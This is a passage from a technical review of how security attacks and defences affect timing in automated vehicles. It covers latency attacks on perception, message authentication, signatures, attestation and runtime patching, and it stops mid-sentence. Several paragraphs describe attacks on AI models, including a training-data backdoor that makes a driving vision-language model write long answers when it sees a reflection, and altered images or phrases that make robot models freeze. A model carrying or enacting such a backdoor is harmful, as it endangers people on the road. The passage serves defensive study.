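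An attack can matter for security even if it causes no missed deadlines. With OC-SORT, 99% of images had at least 21 ms of slack when the change was 4 levels, and at least 7 ms when it was 8. A 10 ms integrity check on the same processor core would normally fit in the slack but might finish late during the attack, as in the scheduling example.

These figures assume that detection and tracking run one after the other. If the tracker works on one image while the detector processes the next, extra tracking time does not reduce the number of images processed per second until tracking takes longer than detection. After that, the pipeline runs at the tracker's speed.

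The attacker in these experiments knows the exact detector and can alter images between the camera and the detector, for instance through a compromised camera driver. An attacker with that much access could also freeze or blank the image, though a small slowdown may be harder to notice. Gu and colleagues leave physical versions of the attack, such as stickers or projected light, to future work.

### An attack by radio

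*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on cooperative perception in which the attacker controls one car and alters the data it sends to another. On a test vehicle's computer, four cooperative perception programs normally took about 40 to 50 ms per frame (one combined set of sensor data). Under attack, they averaged between 1.0 and 4.1 seconds. CoAlign, the worst affected, became more than 90 times slower. At its average of 4.1 seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 57 m before it had a result.

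The headline figures (more than 90 times slower, more than 3 seconds per frame and a 100% success rate) apply only to CoAlign. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a frame as successful if processing takes longer than 1.5 seconds, which happened in only 15% of frames for the least affected program. A faster graphics card reduced CoAlign's average to 1.7 seconds. The researchers loaded sensor data and radio messages from a simulated data set into the vehicle's computer, so the experiment measured computing time on realistic hardware but not how a moving car would react.

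A car can drive without other cars' data. Wang and colleagues note that if an attacker jams the radio link, the victim falls back on its own sensors and loses only the extra range. A car could in principle handle a slow combined result the same way, by discarding it after a time limit. That would work only if the overloaded program did not also slow the processing of the car's own sensor data.

ROBOSAC, a defence against cars that send false data, made the delay worse. To identify these cars, it runs the perception software repeatedly on data from different groups of cars and compares the results. This restored much of the detection accuracy lost to the attack. But each run was already slow, so repeating it raised the slowdown for one program from 81-fold to 778-fold.

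### A sceptical re-test

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit questioned in 2025 whether attacks on the duplicate filter are practical. Their study, EVADE, covered four published attacks, 15 detectors from the YOLO family and seven types of hardware. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe the findings as mixed but weighing heavily against practical impact. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector a car used. Two attacks that rely on one fixed pattern for all images also failed when the researchers changed the data set, even from one collection of driving scenes to another.

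EVADE also found that the attacks could not exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 ms if the filter ran on a graphics processor. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to the filter and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, and a graphics processor can compare that many in time. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a threshold of 2 seconds, while those on YOLOv8 stayed under 500 ms.

Gu and colleagues add several caveats. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long the filter took with artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with the time budgets, rather than timing every attack on every type of hardware. They judged defences by the number of boxes that left the filter, which does not show how much work the filter did. The study covered only one family of detectors.

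Whether a delay counts as a missed deadline also depends on the time budget. Groundswell, an attack that Xia, Gao and Shi published in 2026, raised the running time of a YOLOv5 detector on a desktop graphics card from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. That is well within EVADE's budgets, but it exceeds both their 30 ms limit and the 33 ms between images at 30 images a second. (The attack was also conspicuous, since the detector then found only 18% of the original objects.) In Weng and Yun's simulation, the car usually tolerated 100 ms of delay, so a missed frame deadline may be harmless or serious depending on the car.

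Monteuuis and Petit helped to write both EVADE and *CP-FREEZER*, so their scepticism does not extend to every latency attack. In *CP-FREEZER*, an average of about 1,600 boxes kept CoAlign busy for 4 seconds, whereas in EVADE a graphics processor could handle 25,000 boxes within the time budget. The filtering software probably explains much of this difference. EVADE's detectors produce flat boxes in camera images, while cooperative perception has to compare three-dimensional boxes that may face in any direction. A slowdown measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown on another with different filtering software, even if both use the same kind of filter.

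### Limiting the work

The most direct defence is to limit how many objects enter a computationally intensive step. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call this an admission cap. The cap works without recognising attacks, so an attacker cannot defeat it by making false objects look genuine. It also helps with worst-case analysis because it fixes the largest number of objects that engineers need to consider. Without a cap, a running time measured on ordinary scenes is not a safe upper limit if an attacker can add more objects. Engineers still have to work out how long the hardware takes to process the maximum number.

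Capping a step's output does not limit the work inside it. EVADE tested a setting that limits how many boxes the duplicate filter outputs. Under attack, lowering the limit from 300 to 10 reduced the number of output boxes from 152–300 to 6–8. But in the software tested, the filter processes all the boxes it receives before discarding the surplus, so it can take just as long as before. To protect the filter, the limit has to apply before it starts comparing boxes.

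The lower setting helps the tracker by reducing the number of detections it receives from each image. However, the tracker also keeps objects from earlier images. If it accepts 10 new objects per image and keeps each for 30 images, it may track about 300 at once. SlowTrack remained effective against one tracker even with a limit of 500 detections per image.

TrackShield, another system in the survey, therefore limits how many detections and how many remembered objects enter each comparison step. Under SlowTrack, these caps alone cut the tracking time from 140 to 12.6 ms. Also removing objects that were probably false brought it down to 6.3 ms. The share of images that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%, while the defense added about 1 ms per image. TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy, and the tests did not include an attacker who had adapted to it.

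Caps can also discard real objects. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues placed a cap between the detector and the tracker and measured how many detections from unaltered images it let through. The last column compares the combined running time of detection and tracking under attack with the normal time.

| Detector | Cap per image | Normal detections kept | Running time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
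| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |

With RT-DETR, the strictest cap removed an 8% slowdown but discarded more than half of the normal detections. That tradeoff is not worthwhile, because this attack caused no missed deadlines even without a cap. The test used changes of up to 8 levels. A cap should save more time under a stronger attack, but it would discard just as many normal detections.

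The percentages do not measure how many real objects the car would miss, because some of the discarded detections may have been duplicates or mistakes. The cap keeps the detections with the highest confidence scores, so in a crowded street it might keep ten clearly visible parked cars and discard a partly hidden pedestrian. An attacker who knows about the cap could also try to make false objects rank above real ones, which would reduce accuracy instead of causing delay.

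A cap on detected objects is easiest to set where engineers can estimate a plausible maximum. A motorway has far fewer pedestrians than a square outside a stadium, so a limit that suits one could be dangerous in the other. EVADE's limit of 10 matched the largest number of objects in any one picture from a general photo collection, and Gu and colleagues warn that it would discard genuine detections in dense traffic. If the planner receives a signal that a cap has shortened its list of objects, it could slow the car, but an attacker could exploit that response too.

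A cap also limits delay only in the step where it applies. In one test, TrackShield ran with a tracker that first analyses the appearance of every detection. Under attack, tracking took 10.94 seconds per image, including 10.85 seconds spent analysing appearance before TrackShield's caps applied.

Other defences try to prevent false objects from appearing. The survey reports that the training method in *Can't Slow me Down* raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second on a small Nvidia computer. In EVADE, cleaning the images with a separate neural network brought the number of boxes back to normal, but nobody had adapted the attacks to that defence. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit the work of a whole driving pipeline under attack.

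### Driving models that generate text

Some recent driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and generates text in small pieces called tokens. Each token requires another step of computation, so longer answers take more time. Large driving models can be too slow even without an attacker, as DriveVA was in its road test.

Gu and colleagues list one latency attack aimed specifically at vision-language driving models. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone who tampers with a model's training data can train it to write an abnormally long answer, which takes longer to finish, when a particular kind of reflection appears in the camera image. Without the reflection, the model shows no sign of the tampering, so ordinary test drives might not reveal the problem.

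Researchers have also tested similar models that do not drive. In VLMInferSlow, a 2025 study, altered images increased response times by up to 115% across four models. VidDoS, published in 2026, made three video models more than 15 times slower. If a planner normally answers in half a second, the first increase would bring its response time to about 1.1 seconds, still within DriveVA's deadline of 1.2 seconds, and the second would bring it to more than 7.5 seconds. These figures are only illustrations, because a driving model may produce much shorter answers than a model that describes pictures or videos.

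An attack can also stop a robot from responding usefully without making it do any extra computing. FreezeVLA, a 2025 attack on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, used a single altered image to make the models ignore further instructions in 76% of cases on average. In 2026, Steinberg and Gal tested robots controlled by language models by playing them short phrases that sounded like safety warnings. In the most successful test, the robots halted 98% of the time. A monitor that checks only response times would not detect either attack, because the software can still meet its deadlines.

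Limiting the number of tokens a model can generate also limits its computation, because the model stops computing when it stops generating text. The limit does not cover the time needed to process the images and the question before the first token. It may also cut off a plan before the model has selected a manoeuvre, in which case the car needs another controller that can carry on or stop safely without the model's answer.

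## Measurements of what security checks cost in time

How long a security check takes depends on the check and the hardware that runs it. Checking the authentication code on a single message can take microseconds, while computing a guarantee about a neural network's answer can take minutes.

### Authenticating messages inside the vehicle

The electronic control units (ECUs) in many cars exchange commands over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared cable on which every unit receives every message. Bosch developed CAN in 1983, when attackers needed physical access to a car. CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, so an intruder who controls one ECU can send commands that appear to come from another. *Kicking CAN Down the Road* (2025), a survey of attacks on these networks, rates six of ten kinds of attack on integrity as highly replicable on other systems.

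A message authentication code prevents such forgeries. The sender computes the code from the message, a counter and a secret key shared with the receiver, then sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the two codes match. The counter stops an attacker from recording a genuine brake command and sending it again later.

A common function based on the AES cipher produces a 128-bit authentication code, but a classic CAN frame holds only 64 bits of data, so engineers send only part of the code. *On the Secure and Resilient Design of Connected Vehicles* (Rosenstatter, 2021) analyses a scheme from AUTOSAR, a consortium of car makers and suppliers that publishes a common software architecture. AUTOSAR recommends sending 28 bits of the code and the lowest 4 bits of the counter, which together fill half the frame's data space. The sender can also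 put these bits in a separate frame, but that adds traffic to the cable.

A random guess at a 24-bit code succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts, and a guess at a 28-bit code about once in 268 million. At 50 guesses a second, the first success would take 3.9 days on average with 24 bits and 62 days with 28. An attacker can guess faster, but a flood of rejected messages is easy to detect. A correct guess gets only one message accepted and does not reveal the key.

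The shortened counter can cause longer interruptions than the shortened code. The code depends on the whole counter, so a receiver that has missed some messages must guess the missing bits and recalculate the code for each guess. In Rosenstatter's example, messages arrive every 20 ms and the receiver can recover from a gap of up to 12 messages, or 240 ms. After a longer gap, which a restart might cause, it rejects every genuine message until a synchronisation message arrives. In the worst case, this happens 255 messages, or 5.1 seconds, after the last one it accepted. A car at 110 km/h travels 156 m in that time.

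Sending synchronisation messages more often would shorten the wait but add traffic. Rosenstatter and two colleagues propose a different scheme that resynchronises faster. The retries also affect worst-case execution time, because a receiver must try every permitted guess before rejecting a forged message.

In *Holistic Security Engineering for Software-Defined Road Vehicles*, Püllen (2024) measured how long authentication takes on FlexRay, a network that gives each electronic control unit fixed time slots and often carries steering or braking commands. On a 16-bit NXP processor, software took an average of 15.49 ms to compute the authentication code for one full frame, while a slot lasted only 0.04 ms and a whole communication cycle 5 ms. Püllen attributes the slow computation to the test set-up and cites other implementations that need 0.02 ms or even 0.002 ms.

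Püllen's figures also vary. The same processor completed a chain of 750 such calculations on short inputs in 47 ms, or about 0.06 ms each. A full frame is longer than these inputs, but not by enough to explain a 250-fold difference in time. Engineers therefore can't estimate how long a calculation will take from the name of the algorithm and have to time the actual implementation.

Authentication also uses network capacity. An 8-byte code inside each 254-byte FlexRay frame takes up about 3% of the frame. If the processor is too slow to finish the code within the slot, the sender can put it in a separate, later slot. The codes then take up half the capacity if each data slot has its own, or a quarter if three data slots share one. With a shared code, the receiver must wait for the whole group before it can check the first message. Püllen puts the longest such delay at 3 ms, during which a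 car at 120 km/h travels about 0.1 m.

Transmission errors can make a check fail even when there is no attack. In Püllen's test network, 0.25% of transmissions arrived with errors. With all 75 slots of every cycle in use, that would be about 37 failures a second, so a car that stopped at the first failure would stop almost immediately. Püllen suggests sending the message on both of FlexRay's parallel cables, with half of the code on each. If only one half matches, the receiver accepts the message, replaces the key and reduces the vehicle's driving capabilities. An attacker then has to forge only half the code, but the car still receives steering commands when one cable fails.

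The ECUs also need keys before they can authenticate anything. On a CAN network of seven small computers, Püllen's set-up procedure took 2.32 seconds on average, not including the time to restart the ECUs, and each shared key then took another 27 ms. This delay is harmless in a parked car. If an ECU restarted on the motorway and had to repeat the whole procedure, the car would travel 71 m at 110 km/h before the ECU could authenticate its messages again.

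Newer vehicles have faster processors and send much of their data over Ethernet. In four self-driving prototypes, Püllen found that protecting the messages between software services added about 5.7% to running time on average. In *Robust and Secure Resource Management for Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kukkala (2022) warns that even small additions can make tasks miss deadlines, and proposes choosing key sizes to fit the timing limits. AES runs 10 rounds of calculation with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so a shorter key saves time but gives a smaller security margin.

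Shared keys also cannot show which ECU sent a message, because every ECU that holds the key can produce a valid code. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) points out that MACsec and CANsec, two standard protections for vehicle networks, have this problem when one unit sends to several others. *CAN Disabler* (2026) instead puts a check in the circuit that connects the sending ECU to the cable. The circuit lets through only message types on a fixed list, and no more often than the list allows. This limits what a compromised ECU can send, but only if the attacker cannot change the list. In the paper's measurements, the added delay was well below the interval between messages.

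None of these codes guarantees availability. An attacker can still flood the cable with high-priority messages, which delay genuine ones even if receivers reject the forgeries.

### Verifying messages from other vehicles

Some cars broadcast their position and speed by radio so that others can detect them around corners. They use digital signatures because, if they all shared one secret key, a single stolen copy would let an attacker impersonate any car. The sender signs each message with its own private key, and receivers verify the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from an authority confirms that the public key belongs to a legitimate vehicle, so receivers must verify both the certificate and the message when a sender is new.

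Each car sends about ten messages a second, so a car with 100 neighbours in range receives about 1,000. One processor that did nothing else would have about 1 ms for each message.

*Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) estimates how long verification takes on two small computers. With today's certificates, the authority and the cars both sign with elliptic-curve cryptography. With the proposed hybrid certificates, the cars still do, but the authority signs with Falcon-512, a newer method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

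| Hardware and certificate | Time per message | Messages per second |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, today's certificates | 9.7 ms | 104 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, hybrid | 5.2 ms | 192 |
| Android unit, today's certificates | 14.1 ms | 71 |
| Android unit, hybrid | 7.4 ms | 136 |

The hybrid scheme meets the paper's requirement of 100 verifications a second in the densest traffic. But that requirement is based on a single lane over 300 m, which holds ten cars. At the same density, a four-lane road holds about 80 cars within 300 m ahead and behind. Together they would send 800 messages a second, more than either computer could verify.

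Hardware has improved slowly compared with the load. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) estimated that the 400 MHz processors then planned for field trials could do a few dozen verifications a second. In tests on commercial vehicle radios, *Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI* (2026) found that verification was faster with certificates that contain the sender's public key than with shorter ones from which the receiver must first calculate it.

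One way to reduce the load is to verify each certificate only once and store the result. On the Raspberry Pi, later messages from the same car then take about 4.8 ms, or half the original time. (The hybrid scheme has almost no advantage for these messages, because it speeds up only the certificate check.)

Senders can save radio capacity by attaching the full certificate to one message in five and an 8-byte digest to the others. When a car comes into range, such as one coming out of a side street, receivers cannot verify its messages until they have its certificate. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) puts this delay at several hundred milliseconds or more.

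In selective verification, the receiver reads messages before verifying them and works out which ones would require a response, such as a report of hard braking just ahead. It verifies those first and may never verify a message from a parked car 250 m away. At 4.8 ms per message, a Raspberry Pi could verify about a fifth of 1,000 messages a second, which may be enough in ordinary traffic.

An attacker can exploit the selection by making forged messages look urgent. If 100 of them reach the front of the queue, the car spends 0.48 seconds rejecting them before it can react to a genuine warning behind them. At 110 km/h, it travels about 15 m in that time.

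*SALT-V* (2025) uses full signatures for 10% of messages and fast symmetric codes, similar to those used inside the vehicle, for the other 90%. It reports a computing time of 0.035 ms, 57 times faster than a full signature, which would therefore take about 2 ms. The 0.035 ms probably applies only to the fast codes, because spending 2 ms on one message in ten would make the average at least 0.2 ms. The overall speedup would then be closer to ninefold, which is still enough to handle 1,000 messages a second.

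The radio link may be a tighter limit than the processor. Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) compared the sizes of three quantum-resistant signatures with the radio limits in US standards in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*. Only Falcon-512 fitted into the largest permitted message of 2,481 bytes, so they simulated traffic with Falcon-512 and with today's signatures. The Falcon-512 messages took about 52 ms to arrive on average, but the slowest 5% took more than 97 ms. The radio's schedule may explain most of this difference. Cars reserve a sending slot every 100 ms, so a message ready at a random moment waits 50 ms on average and more than 95 ms one time in twenty.

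Falcon-512 also caused more lost messages. When vehicles had a clear line of sight, it met the 90% delivery target only in the lightest of six traffic levels, while today's signatures met it in the three lightest. Neither met it when buildings or other obstacles blocked the signal. After a lost message, the receiver has to wait another 100 ms for the next one. Abrar and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is radio spectrum, not computing time. That seems right for vehicles with dedicated cryptographic hardware, but on a processor as slow as the Raspberry Pi, computing time could become the limit first.

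A message with a valid signature can still contain false data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a car with a valid identity and takes part in cooperative perception. The attacker shifted the apparent position of another car by up to half a metre per frame, which made the victim brake unnecessarily in 75% of simulated scenarios. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. Detecting false data requires checking the content as well as the signature. Cooperative perception runs 10 to 20 times a second, so the content check has at most 50 to 100 ms per frame.

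### Checking software while it runs

In attestation, a device proves to a verifier which software it is running. The verifier sends a random number, and the device computes a keyed code over that number and its program memory. The verifier then compares the result with the one that correct software would produce. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

The time a check takes grows with the amount of memory checked. At an assumed 200 megabytes a second, a 2-megabyte controller program takes 10 ms to check, while a driving model with a gigabyte of stored weights takes 5 seconds.

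Attestation has the same problem as the integrity check in the scheduling example. If the check can be interrupted, malicious code can move to memory that has already been checked, but an uninterruptible 10 ms check makes the control task miss its deadline.

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2018), in *Remote Attestation of IoT Devices via SMARM*, proposed measuring the memory in pieces and in a secret random order. Control tasks can run between the pieces. If engineers divide the 10 ms check into 100 pieces, each piece delays control by only 0.1 ms. Malicious code does not know which piece comes next, so the best it can do is to keep moving at random. Its chance of escaping one complete pass is

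(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

where n is the number of pieces. For 100 pieces, this is about 37%. Ten passes reduce the chance to roughly 1 in 22,000. With one pass every 100 ms, they take about a second, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 31 m. The calculation assumes that the malicious code fits in one piece and cannot observe the order.

Alternatively, the device can measure itself at scheduled times and store the results until someone collects them. Engineers can schedule these measurements for when the driving tasks leave enough time, but an intruder can come and go between them. If measurements are 10 seconds apart, an intruder who arrives at a random moment and leaves after 2 seconds escapes detection four times out of five, and one who has learned the schedule can escape every time.

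Large programs are easier to measure before a trip. Püllen proposes that a government body check a vehicle's software and certify the vehicle as fit for automated traffic. The body could do this while the vehicle is parked, when no driving deadline applies, but the certificate would not cover changes an attacker made afterwards.

Attestation of program memory also fails to detect attacks that leave the program unchanged. An attacker may corrupt a stored return address so that the processor runs genuine pieces of code in the wrong order. Control-flow integrity prevents this by adding a small check at jumps and returns to confirm that the program allows the destination. These checks do not need a long uninterrupted period, but they slow every protected task.

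Walls, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Control-Flow Integrity for Real-Time Embedded Systems*, added control-flow integrity checks to programs for ARM Cortex-R processors, which are designed for real-time use. They tested more than six million realistic sets of tasks and found that 85% could still meet their deadlines. The rest would need faster hardware, less work or protection for only some of the tasks.

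In the scheduling example, the driving tasks use 85 ms of every 100 ms. If control-flow checks made each task 10% slower, the tasks would use 93.5 ms and still meet their deadlines, but the 10 ms integrity check would no longer fit. At 20%, the driving tasks alone would need 102 ms, more than the 100 ms available. Engineers can save time by protecting only the tasks that handle outside data, such as radio messages, because attackers usually enter through them. However, an intruder who gets in another way can still redirect the unprotected tasks.

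### Checking the neural network's answer

Even when a driving system runs genuine software on genuine data, small changes to an image can make its neural network misidentify an object. A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no change up to a stated size could have altered the network's answer.

The best-known method, randomized smoothing, dates from 2019, when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and takes the network's most frequent answer. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the probability of each answer, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The guaranteed radius, meaning the largest change that the guarantee covers, is

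r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The software has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all n copies agree, it can state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The table shows what this allows if each copy takes 10 ms.

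| Copies, all in agreement | Computing time | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | Almost zero |
| 100 | 1 s | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 10 s | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3.8σ |

Going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times as long but makes the radius only about two and a half times larger, so a car might accept a modest guarantee. Even that requires at least ten copies at this confidence level, and more if some of them disagree. The system in *Beyond Planning* had about 33 ms to spare in each cycle, enough for only three copies at 10 ms each.

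Graphics processors can process many copies at once. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies took about 110 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, or about 1.1 ms per copy. At that rate, 100 copies would take about 110 ms, close to the 100 ms between Autoware's detection cycles, but the card would have no time left for anything else.

Some certified methods avoid sampling. Designers can build a network whose outputs, taken together, never change by more than its input does. The guaranteed radius is then the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by √2, so a single 10 ms pass is enough. Another method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. Both methods restrict how designers build or train the network, which usually makes it less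 accurate on images that nobody has tampered with.

Engineers can also run the slow method on recorded images to estimate how often the network's answers are robust, but this doesn't guarantee a robust answer for the image the car's camera has just taken.

A certificate covers only small changes of the kind that its mathematics describes, not a large sticker or a projected figure, and the network's original answer may be wrong. The guarantee usually applies to a single label for a whole image, whereas a driving system must detect and locate many objects. Repeated runs would also multiply the effect of a latency attack, as they did with ROBOSAC.

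### Several checks on one processor

Most of these measurements are averages for one check running alone. Response-time analysis requires the longest time each check can take while other tasks are running. Püllen's averages over 100 runs, for example, cannot rule out that one run in 10,000 takes several times longer. Other tasks also compete with the check for cache and memory, which may be nearly idle during a bench test.

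Security checks that each fit in the available time may exceed it when combined. The driving tasks in the scheduling example leave 15 ms of every 100 ms. Suppose engineers want to use this time for 100 message codes at 0.02 ms each (2 ms in total), three signatures from other cars at 4.8 ms each (about 14.5 ms) and the 10 ms integrity check. Each type of check would fit alone, but together they need 26.5 ms. Even with only one signature, the total is 16.8 ms. This smaller set would fit if the integrity check ran half as often, but the car could verify only ten signatures a second, enough for one neighbouring car.

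A hardware security module is a separate circuit that stores keys and performs cryptography so that the main processor doesn't have to. However, tasks then have to share the module. If it handles requests one at a time and has just started a 4.8 ms signature, a brake command has to wait almost 5 ms before the module can check its authentication code, which takes 0.02 ms. A bench test of the check alone would not include that wait. Designers can avoid it by letting urgent requests interrupt signatures or by using a separate circuit for authentication codes.

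## Laboratory tests of patching code while it runs

Security checks can detect or block an attack, but the flaw it exploits remains until someone patches the software, which normally requires a restart. Since 2021, several research groups have built systems that patch a program while it runs and have tested them mainly on small development boards.

### Erasing, rewriting and restarting

Many ECUs run their program directly from flash memory, which retains its contents without power. The processor can read any byte of flash, but to overwrite one it must first erase the whole block containing it, called a sector. Erasing sets every bit in the sector to 1, and writing the new data then changes some of those bits to 0. The processor cannot read the memory bank containing that sector during either step, so any program stored in that bank pauses.

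An ordinary firmware update takes the ECU offline, erases the old program, writes the new one, checks it and restarts. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of about 5.9 ms per erasure on the NXP S32K148, an automotive microcontroller with 2 MB of flash. If each erasure clears 4 KB, clearing space for a 1,000 KB program takes 250 erasures, or about 1.5 seconds, not counting the time to write and check the new program. A car at 110 km/h travels about 45 m in that time.

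If the power fails halfway through an update, the ECU has neither a complete old program nor a complete new one and may not start again, which engineers call "bricking". A small recovery program in a separate part of the flash can repeat the update, but the ECU does none of its normal work until the update succeeds.

Storing two copies of the firmware reduces this risk. The ECU runs copy A while an updater writes and checks copy B, then switches to B at the next restart. If the writing fails, A is still complete. However, this takes twice the storage. One firmware image that Liu and colleagues used, based on the real-time operating system Zephyr, took up about 970 KB, so two copies would nearly fill the 2 MB. The ECU must also restart to switch copies, and unless B has its own memory bank, every erasure stops A for about 6 ms.

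A car with duplicate computers, as in BMW's two-channel design, could in principle restart one channel while the other drives, but it would have no fallback during the restart.

### Redirecting a running program

Hotpatching means changing a program's code while it runs. It suits security fixes because many of them are only a few lines long. A typical fix rejects any incoming message that doesn't fit into the memory reserved for it. The updater can leave the flawed program in place, store the fix elsewhere and make the processor jump to the fix when it reaches the flaw. Hotpatching systems differ mainly in what triggers that jump.

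*HERA* (Niesler, Surminski and Davi, 2021) patches running code using the debugging hardware built into many ARM processors. When the program reaches a chosen address, this hardware can replace the instruction there with another, in this case a jump to the fix. A single instruction activates the replacement, so the processor never runs a half-installed patch.

Niesler and colleagues tested HERA on an open-source syringe pump and a heart-rate sensor, which they rebuilt around a development board. Neither device's software had a known flaw, so they added one that let an attacker make the pump deliver a large amount of fluid. In one test, the pump alternated between 12.93-second injections and 1-second pauses. HERA installed the patch during a pause, and the next injection took exactly as long as before. The attack no longer worked on the patched pump. They also fixed a real flaw in FreeRTOS's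 network software.

The debugging hardware supports at most six jumps at once, and newer processors such as the ARM Cortex-M7 don't have it. HERA also keeps its patches in working memory, so they disappear at a restart unless the updater installs them again.

He, Zou and colleagues designed *RapidPatch* (2022) so that one patch could work on many kinds of device. Its patches run in a virtual machine, a program that executes them in isolation from the rest of the firmware. This makes the patches slower, and developers have to rewrite the official fix in the virtual machine's language.

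Salehi and Pattabiraman (2024) automated the rewriting in *AutoPatch*. A compiler adds possible jump points throughout the firmware before it is installed: at the start of functions, after calls to other functions, and in or after loops and branches. When developers publish a fix, AutoPatch picks a suitable jump point and generates an equivalent patch for it. Salehi and Pattabiraman found that the method could fix 56 of 62 publicly listed vulnerabilities. They and two developers from industry reviewed the generated patches by hand and judged them equivalent to the official ones. The jump points take time even when there is no patch, and they slowed test applications by up to 3.7%, compared with up to 0.6% for RapidPatch.

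*Kintsugi* (Mackensen, Niesler and colleagues, 2025) describes a patching system for devices that copy their firmware from flash to working memory at startup and run it from there. The system applies a patch when the operating system switches tasks, so no task can run a half-applied patch. It also protects the patches and the patching software against tampering.

*Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents StackPatch, which patches running programs through the exception handler, the code that a processor runs when it meets an error or a breakpoint. Most embedded processors have one. StackPatch can set a breakpoint at the flaw. The handler then saves the program's state, runs the fix, which may alter that state, and returns to the program. StackPatch repaired 102 of 107 vulnerabilities on boards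 with three processor designs. It supports only single-core processors, and the paper leaves automotive systems to future work.

These success rates may not apply to vehicle software. The flaws came from small operating systems and network libraries, and Zhou and colleagues selected only those with a published source-code fix. The fixes that failed mostly changed either definitions used throughout a program or many parts of the code at once.

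All five systems report delays of a few microseconds (µs) or less, but the figures cover different things.

| System | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HERA | 0.2 µs | The jump to the patch's entry point |
| RapidPatch | Under 8 µs on average | The delay from a patch |
| AutoPatch | 3.3 to 12.7 µs | The jump, finding the patch and running it |
| Kintsugi | 0.6 to 3.4 µs | Overhead, from normal operation to its peak |
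| StackPatch (64 MHz board) | 1.4 to 4.0 µs | The jump and finding the patch, with an empty patch |

AutoPatch's reported average delay of less than 12.7 µs is the top of its range. Salehi and Pattabiraman give a range of 4.5 to 25.6 µs for RapidPatch. Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by timing repairs of the same flaw, which HERA had fixed in FreeRTOS. RapidPatch took 4.1 to 5.4 µs, AutoPatch 3.0 to 4.4 µs and StackPatch 2.0 to 2.8 µs.

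The control task in the scheduling example runs for 2 ms in every 10 ms, so even 12.7 µs would add less than 1% to its execution time. But averages can hide larger delays. Zhou and colleagues patched four flaws in a network server and sent it a long series of requests using two protocols. The average response time rose by 1.2% with one protocol and 2.1% with the other, while the longest rose by 6.3% and 9.7%.

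### Patchlings, a design for vehicles

Liu and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Bosch, built Patchlings for ECUs that control safety-critical functions such as braking. They designed it around the rules for ASIL D, the strictest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262.

Before the firmware ships, a tool inserts short placeholders into its source code, one at the start of each function and of each phase of a task. At a placeholder, the program checks a single bit to see whether the current task has any patches. If it does, a dispatcher uses the location in the code to find the right one. The patch can run before the original code, replace the whole section or change the function's result. It cannot jump into the middle of a section, because that would make the program harder to analyse.

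Each patch also has a list of the tasks it applies to. Suppose a diagnostic task and a brake task both call a flawed function that copies messages, but only the diagnostic task receives messages from outside the car. Developers can patch the function for the diagnostic task alone, so the brake task continues to run code that engineers have already tested. However, the flaw remains in the brake task, and the patch won't protect that task if an attacker later finds a way to send it messages.

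A patch takes time to run, which could make other tasks late. Patchlings therefore reserves a time buffer in each task from the start. Without patches, the processor runs an empty loop at the end of the task until the buffer is used up. When a patch runs, it uses part of the buffer, and the loop becomes shorter by the same amount. Every task still meets its deadline as long as the worst-case execution times are right and the buffer is large enough. A patch that makes a task finish much earlier can also disrupt other tasks that may depend on the usual timing, so developers have to add a delay to such a patch.

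The buffers use processor time even if no patch arrives. In the scheduling example, buffers of 5% would raise the driving tasks' total from 85 ms to 89.25 ms in every 100 ms. That would leave 10.75 ms instead of 15 ms for security checks, which is just enough for the 10 ms integrity check.

Patchlings stores its patches in flash so that they survive a restart, but it never erases flash during normal operation. It adds each new patch in the empty space after the previous one, writing the code first and then a record of its location. If the power fails before the record is written, no record points to the incomplete patch. At the next start, the ECU checks for damaged sectors and uses a spare sector to restore the patches that were still intact. This takes 20 to 25 ms and happens before the critical tasks begin.

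### The braking test

To check whether storing a patch disturbs urgent work, Liu and colleagues ran a high-priority brake task with a deadline of 500 µs on the NXP board. They then installed a patch for an unrelated task with a lower priority. If the brake task has to wait for the flash, it meets its deadline only if

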